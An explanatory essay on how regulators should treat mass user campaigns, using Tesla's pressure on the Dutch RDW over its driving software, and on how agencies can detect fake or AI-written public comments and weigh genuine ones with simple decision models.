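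Carmakers in Europe pay for the reviews of their products. In April 2025 the RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account for every employee on the project. It also objected to paying for five RDW staff to visit its factory near Berlin. A week after Tesla complained about the bill, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward".

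The RDW conceded several points. Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector travel to watch the tests, and the RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. Tesla resisted a meeting about how it updates the software over the internet. An RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question Tesla's process. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports that Tesla also asked for advance information about the planned tests and for the names of the safety drivers, and that the RDW agreed.

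Some of these concessions are more worrying than others. An inspector can probably observe many tests well over a video link. Advance notice matters more if it lets a company tune its software for the routes or maneuvers the authority chose, though some notice may be necessary to run a test safely. The light treatment of updates could matter most in the long run, because an update can change how a car drives after the authority has finished testing it.

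Tesla also pressed for secrecy. In April 2025 an employee asked the RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document and said Tesla could provide no more information until the RDW had settled the matter. The RDW replied that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has not withheld anything at Tesla's request. Outsiders still can't check the review that other countries are relying on, and the RDW blacked out large parts of the emails it released.

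Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and were concerned about the RDW's impartiality, partly because its staff wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives with Tesla. The RDW did not comment on the emails themselves. It said that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the process and "does not compromise the independence or thoroughness of our assessment".

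The RDW's friendly emails to Tesla can be partly defended. Approving a new kind of system takes months of cooperation with the only company that understands it, and a friendly tone is an easy way to maintain that cooperation. The RDW also spent more than 18 months reviewing the system and did not approve it by Tesla's preferred date.

### What the safety statistics changed

Tesla's figures came in two sets. One was American. Four days after the Dutch approval, Komusanac sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that Teslas using the software travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, and that it could have saved 32,000 lives. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* explains why researchers rejected these claims:

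- Tesla counted only its own crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with a national rate that includes much milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.
- The estimate of lives saved assumes that a Tesla using the software replaces every vehicle in the country, including trucks and motorcycles.

Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

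For the other set, which was European, Tesla compared cars that its professional drivers were testing with cars that ordinary owners were driving by hand. The test cars had covered too little distance to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as honking, hard braking and sharp cornering. Seven researchers told Reuters that some of these are weak indicators of crash risk, and that the study provides no evidence that the software prevents fatal crashes. Tesla concedes in its small print that the results don't show cause and effect.

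The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament in June that the disputed statistics had "played no part" in the RDW's conclusion. A statement from Norway's road authority partly supports him. The authority had seen the data that the RDW shared with other regulators, and said they differed from the figures on Tesla's website. It told drivers that Tesla's published figures made the cars look safer than the regulators' data did.

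The RDW's analysis may share a weakness with Tesla's European study, though. It also compared test cars using the software with recent Teslas without it. Ordinary Dutch owners couldn't use the software before the approval, so trained drivers were presumably supervising it in these test cars too, and some of the apparent benefit could be due to them. The RDW may have corrected for this, but nobody outside the agency can tell.

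Greece provides the best evidence that Tesla's statistics influenced a decision. When the country announced in May that it aimed to approve the software, a regulator there cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a very significant drop in accidents. The transport ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's. Regulators also received Tesla's figures from owners who quoted them.

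### Whether the pressure is working

The emails show that pressure changed how the RDW carried out its review, but not that it changed the result, because the software might have passed anyway. The October investigation's headline nonetheless ended "The Pressure Is Working", and the article argued that Tesla's strategy had worked "so far" because the company had won the Dutch approval.

Some European regulators, who have no obvious reason to flatter Tesla, have praised how the software drives. Frank Schack Rasmussen, a Danish regulator, wrote in October 2025 that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch regulator said one had handled the roads around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris well. Finland's transport agency said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted whether drivers could take over safely after a sudden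 mistake.

Regulators also put pressure on Tesla. France, Germany and others held back their support until Tesla had cut the speed margin, tightened its checks on drivers and given up a name it had used for years. The regulators got much of what they wanted on these points, which is evidence against the idea that they simply gave in to pressure from Tesla.

The speed margin reflects badly on the RDW. Until the autumn, a driver could apparently set the car to do 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 80. The RDW may have reasoned that the driver is responsible and can speed in any car. But its counterparts abroad thought the setting unacceptable, and they could see the problem without secret test data. The RDW was therefore more lenient than they were on at least one safety question, though we still don't know whether Tesla's pressure influenced it.

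The RDW's files on BMW and Ford could help to settle this. If the RDW also let those companies see test plans in advance and watched their tests remotely, it gave Tesla no special treatment. If it didn't, the pressure probably had some effect. If the RDW set its standards for passing the software before the tests and hasn't changed them since, that would be good evidence that an approval was coming anyway. If it relaxed a standard after Tesla complained, that would suggest the pressure distorted the decision.

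Other countries could check the parts of the review where the RDW gave way to Tesla. France said in September that it would run its own tests. Surprise tests on routes Tesla had not seen would show whether advance notice had made the software look better than it was, and examining its updates closely would cover what the RDW chose to leave out. If the software did as well as it had in the Dutch tests, Tesla's pressure probably reduced the work of the review without making the decision worse.

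Evidence about the effect of the owners' emails will be harder to find. Comparing how soon countries approved the software with how many emails each received could mislead, because Tesla has the most enthusiasts where its cars are popular, and governments there may already have been better disposed towards the software. It would be more informative to compare the dates on which officials changed their positions with the dates of the emails and of Tesla's technical concessions. The French minister's stated objections, for example, were to speeding and driver monitoring, and he supported the software after Tesla had changed both.

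## Checking who is really writing

Tesla's post on X made clear who had prompted its owners' emails. An agency usually has less evidence. Its inbox fills suddenly, a decision is due within weeks, and staff can't tell from a message alone whether the person named on it sent it. They can start with the checks that a computer can do in an afternoon. Contacting senders takes more work, so it can wait until staff know which messages to ask about.

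In its advice to agencies, the Administrative Conference of the United States distinguished mass comments from computer-generated comments, which are written by software, and from falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who didn't submit them. A letter can be all three. A mass comment can also be entirely honest, so finding thousands of identical letters doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.

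### Messages with the same wording

A computer can measure how far two messages overlap by cutting each into every run of three consecutive words and counting the runs they share. Take two invented messages:

- Please approve this system because it will save lives on our roads.
- Please approve this system because it will save lives on European roads.

Each message has 12 words and therefore ten runs, starting with "please approve this". Eight runs appear in both messages, two appear only in the first and two only in the second. The messages therefore share eight of 12 different runs, for a score of 8/12, or 0.67. Identical messages score 1, and messages with no run in common score 0. A small edit lowers the score less in a longer letter. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word letter leaves the score at 0.97. Staff choose a cutoff, group the messages that score above it, and read one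 from each group along with anything individual senders added.

This kind of analysis worked well on the 22 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received about net neutrality in 2017. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a campaign of 1.3 million comments that Jeff Kao found in the docket. Software had assembled them from interchangeable phrases. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each part can take 6,561 forms, so few of the comments were exact copies, but the parts always came in the same order. Twenty campaigns of duplicated comments accounted for 17 million comments. Fewer than 800,000 comments looked both unique and authentic, and by some estimates over 99% of those favored keeping the net neutrality rules.

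The other comments were not all fake. New York's attorney general later counted nearly 18 million fakes, which leaves at least three million comments that failed the test of uniqueness but that she did not class as fake. Many of them presumably came from people who used an advocacy group's template and agreed with it. While ACUS was drafting its advice, Free Press, a group that campaigned for net neutrality, argued that agencies must not treat comments from the public at large like fraudulent ones. In its final version, ACUS suggests that organizers submit one comment with many signatures, and that agencies may post a single example of an identical letter as long as they include every copy in the total. It also asks agencies that have the resources to report the number of identical letters separately.

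Matching text doesn't show whether the names are real, and checking that the named people exist catches only some of the fakes. The student who filed millions of the net neutrality comments invented the names, so comparing them with address records would probably have exposed many of them. The same check would have missed the comments from the broadband industry's contractors, who used real people's names.

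Investigators eventually traced much of the fraud. Insurance Journal (2023) attributes about 4.8 million fake comments to one marketing firm, Fluent, and smaller numbers to two others, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence. The three firms paid $4.4 million in penalties in 2021, Arbel reported, and three more companies settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000. The same industry campaign had sent half a million fake letters to Congress, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). But the attorney general never identified the source of another 1.6 million comments, Axios reported, and her findings came more than three years after the commission had voted to repeal the rules. Officials who have to decide during a campaign can't expect such a thorough investigation, or forgers as careless as these. The 2017 fraud came to light because it was "relatively crude",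 as Schneier (2021) put it.

### Time and place of sending

Each electronic message has a timestamp and usually some trace of the account, internet address or software that sent it. Hundreds of messages from one machine, or messages sent at equal intervals through the night, suggest automation.

In an experiment in October 2019, Weiss submitted computer-generated comments on Idaho's request for federal permission to impose work-reporting requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, after replacing the place names with Idaho ones. Weiss used the model to generate 179,034 comments, read about 2,000 of them, and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop submitted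 these over four days, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. Weiss then told the agency which ones they were and withdrew them. Excluding the survey that followed, the experiment cost less than $100.

The program sent about ten comments an hour at irregular intervals, so their timing would hardly have stood out. But the first 897 came from a single internet address in Massachusetts, before the website started refusing them. The program then sent the other 104 without trouble from 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Sorting the comments by address would have revealed 90% of the fakes, but a more careful forger would have rotated addresses from the start.

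Weiss points out that blocking suspicious addresses could shut out real people who comment from the same place, such as supporters at a campaign event, and that blocking foreign addresses could exclude soldiers stationed abroad. Companies that mobilize users also produce odd patterns without fraud. If an app shows its users a prompt at five in the afternoon, thousands of real messages may arrive by six, all through the company's server. The agency can ask the company when it sent the prompt and check whether the surge followed.

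A website can also make automated submission harder. Regulations.gov, where most US federal agencies take comments, uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. It lets organizations submit comments in bulk, but no faster than 50 a minute or 500 an hour, according to Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*. At the hourly limit, 20,000 comments would take 40 hours, so the cap protects the website from overload more than it protects officials from a patient campaigner. Weiss also proposed sending each commenter a code by email or phone. A determined forger could obtain thousands of addresses, but would leave a trail for investigators. Such steps burden people who want to stay anonymous and people who find them difficult, including some disabled people.

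### Senders who act together

A single message may look ordinary even if its sender is coordinating with many others. On social media, researchers can look for coordination by linking accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at nearly the same time. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch et al., 2022) applied this method to the campaigns in Twitter's public archive of astroturfing accounts. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted the same message as another account almost simultaneously, which ordinary users hardly ever did. The researchers' explanation is that people who post because a boss told them to have little reason to write anything original.

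Their figure probably overstates how many accounts the method would find in a new campaign. The archive contains only campaigns that Twitter had already caught, and Twitter may have caught some of them because of their coordination.

The method is also harder to use on letters to a regulator, because most people who write to an agency do so only once, while a Twitter account has a long history. Staff can still compare proceedings, looking for the same list of names in several unrelated cases or for one email account behind many names. But they will miss a forger who uses each name only once. It is also normal for members of a union or an owners' club to send the same words on the same day. This shows that somebody organized them, and they may say so openly.

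### Asking the people named

None of these checks can establish that a particular person sent a particular message. That requires asking the person, which can be as simple as replying to the message. Takemura recounts in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them hadn't sent them.

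To estimate how common the problem is, staff need a random sample. Suppose they contact 200 senders and 80 reply, of whom 48 confirm that they wrote and 32 deny it. Denials make up 40% of the replies, but the share of false messages among all 200 could be much lower or higher, because 120 people didn't answer. If all of them wrote their messages, 32 of the 200 are false, or 16%. If none of them did, 152 are false, or 76%. The range for the whole docket is wider, at about 11% to 82%, because the 200 are only a sample.

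A missing reply doesn't show whether a message was genuine. Invented people can't reply, so fakes could be more common among the unanswered messages than the replies suggest. Real people whose names somebody stole may be angry and answer at once, which would have the opposite effect. Sincere senders may have lost interest or taken the agency's question for a scam.

Following up with the first 200 people is better than contacting another thousand if most of them won't answer either. If staff phoned the 120 who didn't answer, reached 90 and heard another 27 denials, the possible share of false messages in the sample would narrow to between 29.5% and 44.5%. Detecting whether there is substantial forgery takes fewer answers. If 5% of messages are false, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 randomly chosen senders will deny writing, provided all 60 answer truthfully.

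It is safer for staff to contact people by post, or by phone using a number from an independent source, than by email, because a forger who supplied the email addresses would receive the question. Some denials will be mistaken, because people forget what they clicked on or because someone else in the household agreed, as could happen with the automated phone calls in the pipeline case that Wohlfarth complained about. Staff can estimate how often this happens by putting the same question to people whose letters show no sign of a campaign. If 5% of them also deny writing, denials from a similar share of the main sample may be mistaken.

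South Coast AQMD, the Southern California air quality regulator, tried this check on the 20,000 CiviClick messages it received. The proposed rules would have charged fees on new gas heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones, and agency staff estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee. It is uncertain whether the messages decided the vote, because a federal prosecutor had also warned of a legal challenge, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

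Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes how staff first examined language patterns and submission data. Among the oddities they found, Takemura mentions an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several messages in different people's names that came from the same CiviClick email address. The shared address is suspicious, though the platform might only have mailed real people's letters from its own account. Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

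| | Contacted | Replied | Denied writing | Denials as share of replies | Possible share of false messages in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented example** | 200 | 80 | 32 | 40% | 16% to 76% |
| **South Coast AQMD** | 172 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 2% to 99% |

The agency rightly concluded that it could not judge the whole batch. Its result shows little more than that three people said the messages in their names were false. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (QOSHE, 2026) reports that a Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied writing. The Sierra Club supported the rules, and nothing indicates that it chose the four at random, but their denials make it less likely that a few isolated mistakes explain the false messages.

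CiviClick denies sending any message without consent. Its chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people in the region. Twenty thousand is about 4% of that, which is a believable response to a well-targeted appeal. The volume alone is therefore weak evidence of forgery. The company could settle much of the argument by producing its records of who agreed to what, and when.

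In the San Francisco area, software from another firm, Speak4, sent regulators similar messages for a coalition organized by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Reporters found at least ten people who had not consented to messages sent in their names. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. When Takemura reported on the Los Angeles case in early 2026, nobody had opened a formal investigation, and the agency was considering a "more aggressive" way to check the messages.

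Contacting senders also won't reveal who paid. In the San Francisco case, the evidence about money came from lobbying disclosures. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) used them to show that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the quarter when the Council campaigned against the rules. The Council did not answer questions about what the payment was for.

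Once an agency knows that a message is falsely attributed, it has to protect the person named on it. ACUS recommends letting people disown comments even after the deadline, and removing their names or the whole comment from the public file if they ask. The agency should record any removal. If it relies on a comment it knows is falsely attributed, perhaps because the argument is good, it should publish an anonymous version and say where the argument came from.

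### Letters that AI has written

The overlap score fails when AI rewords the messages. A language model could turn the first sample message into "I hope you allow this software soon, since fewer people would die in crashes." The request and the reason are the same, but the two messages share no three-word run, so they score 0. If 20,000 letters varied like this, grouping software would put each one in its own group. According to the Brookings essay, such variety would strain agencies' tools and slow their work, because the law requires them to consider every significant comment.

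Software that compares meaning instead of wording would group the two messages together again, but it would also group messages from strangers who had independently reached the same opinion. It can help staff decide what to read, but not determine whether anyone organized the senders.

Reading long AI-written submissions has become a burden for officials, although in January 2023 the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) thought ChatGPT "seems unlikely to introduce novel problems" for public comments. False names and mass mailings were already problems. In 2026 Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals from people refused information by public bodies, stopped taking appeals by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reported that staff had complained of long AI-written submissions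 full of errors. Appellants now have to use the post or a web form with a word limit. One official pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form, and others worried about appellants who are uncomfortable with computers. The form does make it easier for staff to find the appeal itself.

Readers in Weiss's study could not tell AI text from human writing. Weiss showed 108 people a mixture of machine-written and other comments from the Idaho proceeding, after a preliminary test had excluded those who missed obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They labeled 31% of the machine's comments as bot-written, and 33% of the real ones. The real comments they suspected tended to contain typos, capital letters or leftover template text, such as "[Insert Comment Here]". An agency that relied on this kind of judgment would mostly discard letters from people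 who write carelessly. A trained official might do better than Weiss's readers, who were online workers and spent about 13 seconds on each comment. But Weiss used GPT-2, which is primitive compared with the models people use now.

Detection software has improved, though unevenly. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that seven detectors, on average, misclassified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium-length or longer passages, while an open-source one did badly. But comments are often only a few sentences long, and newer models may be harder to detect. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human writing would flag 180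 letters in a docket where people wrote 18,000 themselves.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether the named sender approved a letter, because software can write a letter that a real person asked for, and a forger can write one by hand. CiviClick's chief executive says the company did not use AI in the Los Angeles campaign. If that is true, a detector would not have flagged the three messages whose supposed senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick does offer clients an AI tool that writes letters from people's answers to questions about how a measure would affect them. Such a letter may express its sender's opinion better than a template would.

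An opinion can be genuine even if AI helped write it. The Brookings essay describes someone who asks a chatbot to write a comment supporting a rule on fireworks because fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets. The reason is that person's own, and someone who writes English poorly may have no other practical way to explain it to a federal agency.

California has written this distinction into law with Senate Bill 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may use AI for their own messages as long as they send no more than an ordinary person might, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The ban does not cover forgery without AI, which other laws would have to address. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that meet the standards of an earlier California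 act, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes those tools as identifying audio, images and video, so they do not help with written comments. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud.

AI is a more serious problem when it adds facts the sender never supplied. Weiss's model wrote comments in the voices of a physician, a diabetic parent and a social worker with 35 years' experience, none of whom existed. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the alarm about fake comments is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of what the comment process is for.

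When an agency is looking for sound arguments rather than counting supporters, the wrong name on an argument matters little if anyone can check the reasoning. But testimony depends on who is giving it. If an owner writes that their car braked for no reason at a particular junction, the agency should ask for the date and place and compare them with the car's data, whether or not a chatbot wrote the letter.

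### Real users, openly asked

If the RDW had run every one of these checks on the emails from Tesla's owners, it might have found some shared phrases, and it would probably have found that many emails arrived soon after Tesla's post, as expected when people answer a public appeal. It would also have found that the owners wrote from their own accounts and had no history of acting together in other cases. Nearly all of them would presumably have confirmed that they sent the emails.

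A company with enough satisfied customers, as Tesla had, does not need to invent supporters or hide its part in a campaign. An AI company could even have its chatbot help each user write a different letter. The checks would confirm that the senders are real and agree with what they sent, but not that the product is safe.

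## Working out what the messages should change

A genuine message is evidence only about things its sender was in a position to know.

### What users can and can't know

Users are the best judges of whether a product is useful to them. They know whether the software makes a long drive less tiring and what they lose by waiting another year for it, neither of which a regulator can measure on a test track. They also notice faults that come up in everyday use.

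A few dozen specific complaints from American drivers about such faults made up most of the case for a federal investigation. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, began investigating Teslas that had broken traffic laws while using the American version of the software. Its opening record lists 58 incidents in a fleet of about 2.9 million cars, and 44 of the incidents came from complaints to its defects office. Eighteen complaints and one media report concerned red lights, according to the journalist David Shepardson.

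Complaints were much less useful for identifying crashes. They were the source for only three of the 14 crashes on that list, and for none of the nine in NHTSA's separate investigation of how the software performs in poor visibility. The agency learned of those nine from the manufacturer, mandatory crash reports or the media. Drivers can see when the car runs a red light, but they probably can't tell when its cameras lose track of the vehicle ahead.

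Fatal crashes are too rare for an owner to judge the software's safety from experience. The Dutch rate is one road death per 200 million kilometers, a distance that would take someone who drives 15,000 kilometers a year about 13,000 years to cover. Even if the software were twice as deadly as ordinary driving, the owner would have a better than 99.98% chance of getting through a year without a fatal crash. The owner of a dangerous car is therefore almost as likely as the owner of a safe one to say "I've used it for a year and never had a problem."

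Owners can't easily learn about these accidents from public records either. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation in which the three crashes had to be found in redacted federal filings. The accidents also harm people outside the car. One of the crashes behind the visibility investigation killed a pedestrian, according to CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026).

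Comparing the product with its alternatives is even harder. An owner can compare driving with the software to driving without it, but can't tell how many crashes another company's automatic braking would have prevented. Many owners rely on the manufacturer for such comparisons. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) warned that Tesla's weak safety statistics might affect both how drivers use the software and how the public understands it.

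A user campaign also leaves out people who could correct the regulator's impression of the software. Customers who gave it up after a frightening drive have little reason to answer the company's appeal. Neither do people who found it mildly useful and don't care much what the regulator does. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a model in which some information never reaches the political leader because the people who hold it are too apathetic to act.

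People at risk from a product can sometimes get a regulator's attention without a company's help if someone documents the danger. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petitioner had supplied three links to video footage, which the agency can check regardless of who sent it.

### How far a message should move an estimate

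An official can work out how much a message matters by asking how likely it would be if the product were safe enough, and how likely if it weren't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the message shouldn't change the official's estimate of how likely the product is to be safe enough. The further the ratio is from 1, the more that estimate should move.

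Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator's own tests make it 70% probable that a driving system is safe enough. The company then asks its users to write in, and a large number send praise. The company has many happy customers and a good mailing list, so this much praise is 95% likely if the system is safe enough and 90% likely if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, 700 would involve safe systems, and 665 of those systems would receive this much praise. So would 270 of the 300 unsafe ones. The system is therefore safe in 665 of the 935 cases with this much praise, or about 71%.

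Suppose that instead of the praise, the regulator receives an unprompted report of a specific fault, such as the car failing to detect a particular kind of barrier. Such a report is 2% likely if the system is safe enough and 30% likely if it isn't. It would arrive in 14 of the 700 safe cases and 90 of the 300 unsafe ones, so the probability that the system is safe enough falls from 70% to 14 in 104, or about 13%. This single report changes the estimate by 57 points, compared with one point for the flood of praise.

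With the same numbers, a failed campaign would be more informative than a successful one. If a flood of praise is 95% likely for a safe system and 90% likely for an unsafe one, a poor response is twice as likely for the unsafe system (10%) as for the safe one (5%). A poor response would reduce the estimated probability that the system is safe from 70% to about 54%, but the company doesn't have to announce that the campaign failed.

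The calculation treats the messages as one piece of evidence because a single appeal produced them all. Battaglini and Bénabou show in *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination* that activists who share their information and coordinate their actions have the same effect as a single lobbyist. An official who instead treated each message as independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 95/90, would reach 97% after only 50 messages.

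Specific reports can mislead too. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, reported that NHTSA turned down a petition covering an estimated 2.2 million Teslas because it found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents. A driver who presses the wrong pedal may sincerely report that the car accelerated by itself. If such a report were 20% likely for a safe system and 30% likely for an unsafe one, it would lower the estimated chance that the system is safe only from 70% to 61%. Opponents of a product can also look for faults. A taxi union that asks thousands of members to film robotaxis will collect some alarming footage even if the cars are safer than human drivers, so an official should ask how many hours of driving the members watched to get it.

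### How sure a regulator has to be

Whether 71% is enough depends on what the regulator stands to gain or lose by approving. Let *p* be the probability that the product is safe enough, *B* the benefit of approving it if it is, and *H* the harm of approving it if it isn't, both compared with refusing. On average, approval gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*H*. It does more good than harm when the gain is larger than the loss:

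*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. If a wrongful approval does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, then *B* = 1, *H* = 4 and the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. A regulator who is only 71% confident that approval would be correct should refuse.

The formula comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the original version as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which is equivalent. They warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefits and harms. A regulator could make this mistake by lowering *p* because of the risk of crashes and then subtracting the same crashes from *B*.

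Now suppose that refusing brings a political penalty, *K*, from angry emails, hostile news coverage and a call from the minister's office. The regulator will approve if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than −*K*, so the threshold falls to (*H* − *K*)/(*B* + *H*). If *K* = 1, the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. A regulator whose estimate is 71% now approves a product it would have refused before the campaign. It would also have approved at 70%, its estimate before any messages arrived, so what the users wrote made no difference. The product is no safer, and approving it causes an average net loss of about 0.44, nearly half the benefit of a correct approval.

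This is distortion, because the pressure has moved the decision away from what the evidence supports. An official can check for this by working out the decision with *K* set to zero, using values of *B* and *H* they would defend in public. If the pressure changes that decision, it has distorted it. At 85% the regulator would approve with or without the campaign, so there would be no distortion, even if the company thanked its users for the approval.

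Regulators can often wait for more evidence instead of deciding at once. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat when it is above the upper one, and test further when it is in between. For the regulator at 71%, a free and conclusive test would be worth 0.71 on average, because the regulator could approve the system in the 71% of cases where it is safe and refuse it in the rest. A campaign penalizes waiting as well as refusal, so it can lead a regulator to skip a worthwhile test.

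### Pressure on an overcautious regulator

The same formula gives the best argument for user campaigns. Suppose the real harm of a wrongful approval is still 4, but officials expect so much blame for a crash that they act as if the harm were 9. Their threshold rises to 9/10, so they refuse a product that is 85% likely to be safe enough, although the evidence supports approving it. If a campaign adds a political penalty of 1 for refusing, the threshold falls to (9 − 1)/10, the 80% that the real harm justifies.

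| Invented case | *B* | *H* as the regulator treats it | *K* | Threshold | Decision at 71% | Decision at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence only** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 80% | Refuse | Approve |
| **With a user campaign** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 60% | Approve | Approve |
| **With fear of blame** | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% | Refuse | Refuse |
| **With both** | 1 | 9 | 1 | 80% | Refuse | Approve |

*Protection without Capture* (2004), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, gives a fuller model of a regulator caught between blame and demand. The agency wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, and it sees approval as irreversible because recalling a harmful product would confirm that it had made a mistake. As trial results come in, the agency updates its estimate of the product's danger, and it approves the product once the estimate falls to a set limit. The limit is strict at first,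 because waiting still brings useful information, and loosens as there is less left to learn.

The limit depends on the agency's payoff from approving. For a drug, the payoff grows with the number of patients it would help who have no alternative, and with a "political multiplier", the number of people who press for approval for each patient. Organized demand therefore speeds up approval without changing the estimate of danger. If the multiplier doubles, so does the danger the agency will eventually accept. In a made-up example, an agency that would have approved a drug only if it harmed fewer than five people a year would now accept up to ten.

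Carpenter also suggests that pressure could corrupt the estimate itself. Patients who testify that a drug worked for them may be describing a placebo effect, and an agency that doesn't allow for this may overrate the drug and underrate its dangers. Similarly, an owner who has attentively supervised a car's driving software for a year may credit the software with an accident-free record that was partly their own doing.

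Carpenter's model shows that a quick approval is not necessarily a sign of favoritism. An agency with no favorites would still, on average, move faster for companies it knows well, even some with below-average safety records, because it is less uncertain about their products. It would also usually move faster for the first product to meet a need, because people who already have something that works stop pressing for more. So the RDW could have approved Tesla's software before a rival's without being under Tesla's influence.

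Carpenter's model explains how an agency behaves but not how much danger it should accept. The defense of campaigns depends on how much it should accept, because campaigns are justified only if the regulator is too cautious to begin with. An outsider can't distinguish a regulator that demands 90% because it fears headlines from one that demands it because it thinks harm to a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk, should count for more than an owner's convenience. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this kind of judgment in their formula as a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. A company that calls a regulator overcautious may only be disagreeing with it about that weight.

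Pressure also has to be the right size. In the example, a political cost of 1 corrected the threshold because the regulator was treating the harm as 9. Had it been treating the harm as 6, a cost of 0.4 would have been enough, and a cost of 1 would have lowered the threshold too far, to 71%. But the size of a campaign depends on how many customers the company can contact and how much they like the product, not on how overcautious the regulator is, so a campaign could correct a decision only by luck. Officials who suspect that they are too afraid of blame would do better to write down their values for *B* and *H* and let people challenge those values.

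### Does a message have to take effort?

Many officials discount one-click messages because they take almost no effort to send. There is a good theoretical reason to do so, though it doesn't hold in every case.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, analyze an official who has to decide how strictly to regulate a project without knowing whether its harm is low or high. An interest group knows the answer but always wants milder rules than the official does. If lobbying is free and the group's bias is more than half the gap between the two levels of harm, the group will always claim that the harm is low, and the official will ignore it. If lobbying is expensive enough, the group will lobby only when the harm really is low and strict rules would be a serious mistake, so the official can believe the group. With a gap of 2 and a bias of 1.5, for example, the cost has to be between 2 and 10.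 Below 2, the group would lobby even when the harm is high, and above 10, it wouldn't lobby at all.

The company can't gain credibility this way. It wants mild rules whether the harm is low or high, so officials can't infer the level of harm from its spending. But it can secretly pay the group's costs when the harm is high. An official who knows this is possible can't trust the group's lobbying and settles for an average policy. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that officials would benefit from forcing companies to disclose such payments, though companies could then switch to other methods, such as openly funding their critics.

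A prompt and a prewritten letter are also subsidies, but an official can take them into account when the appeal is made openly. Some firms have instead faked the effort of writing. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of a public relations firm who described writing letters for people who had agreed over the phone, using varied stamps and envelopes and, for elderly women, "little kitty cat stationery".

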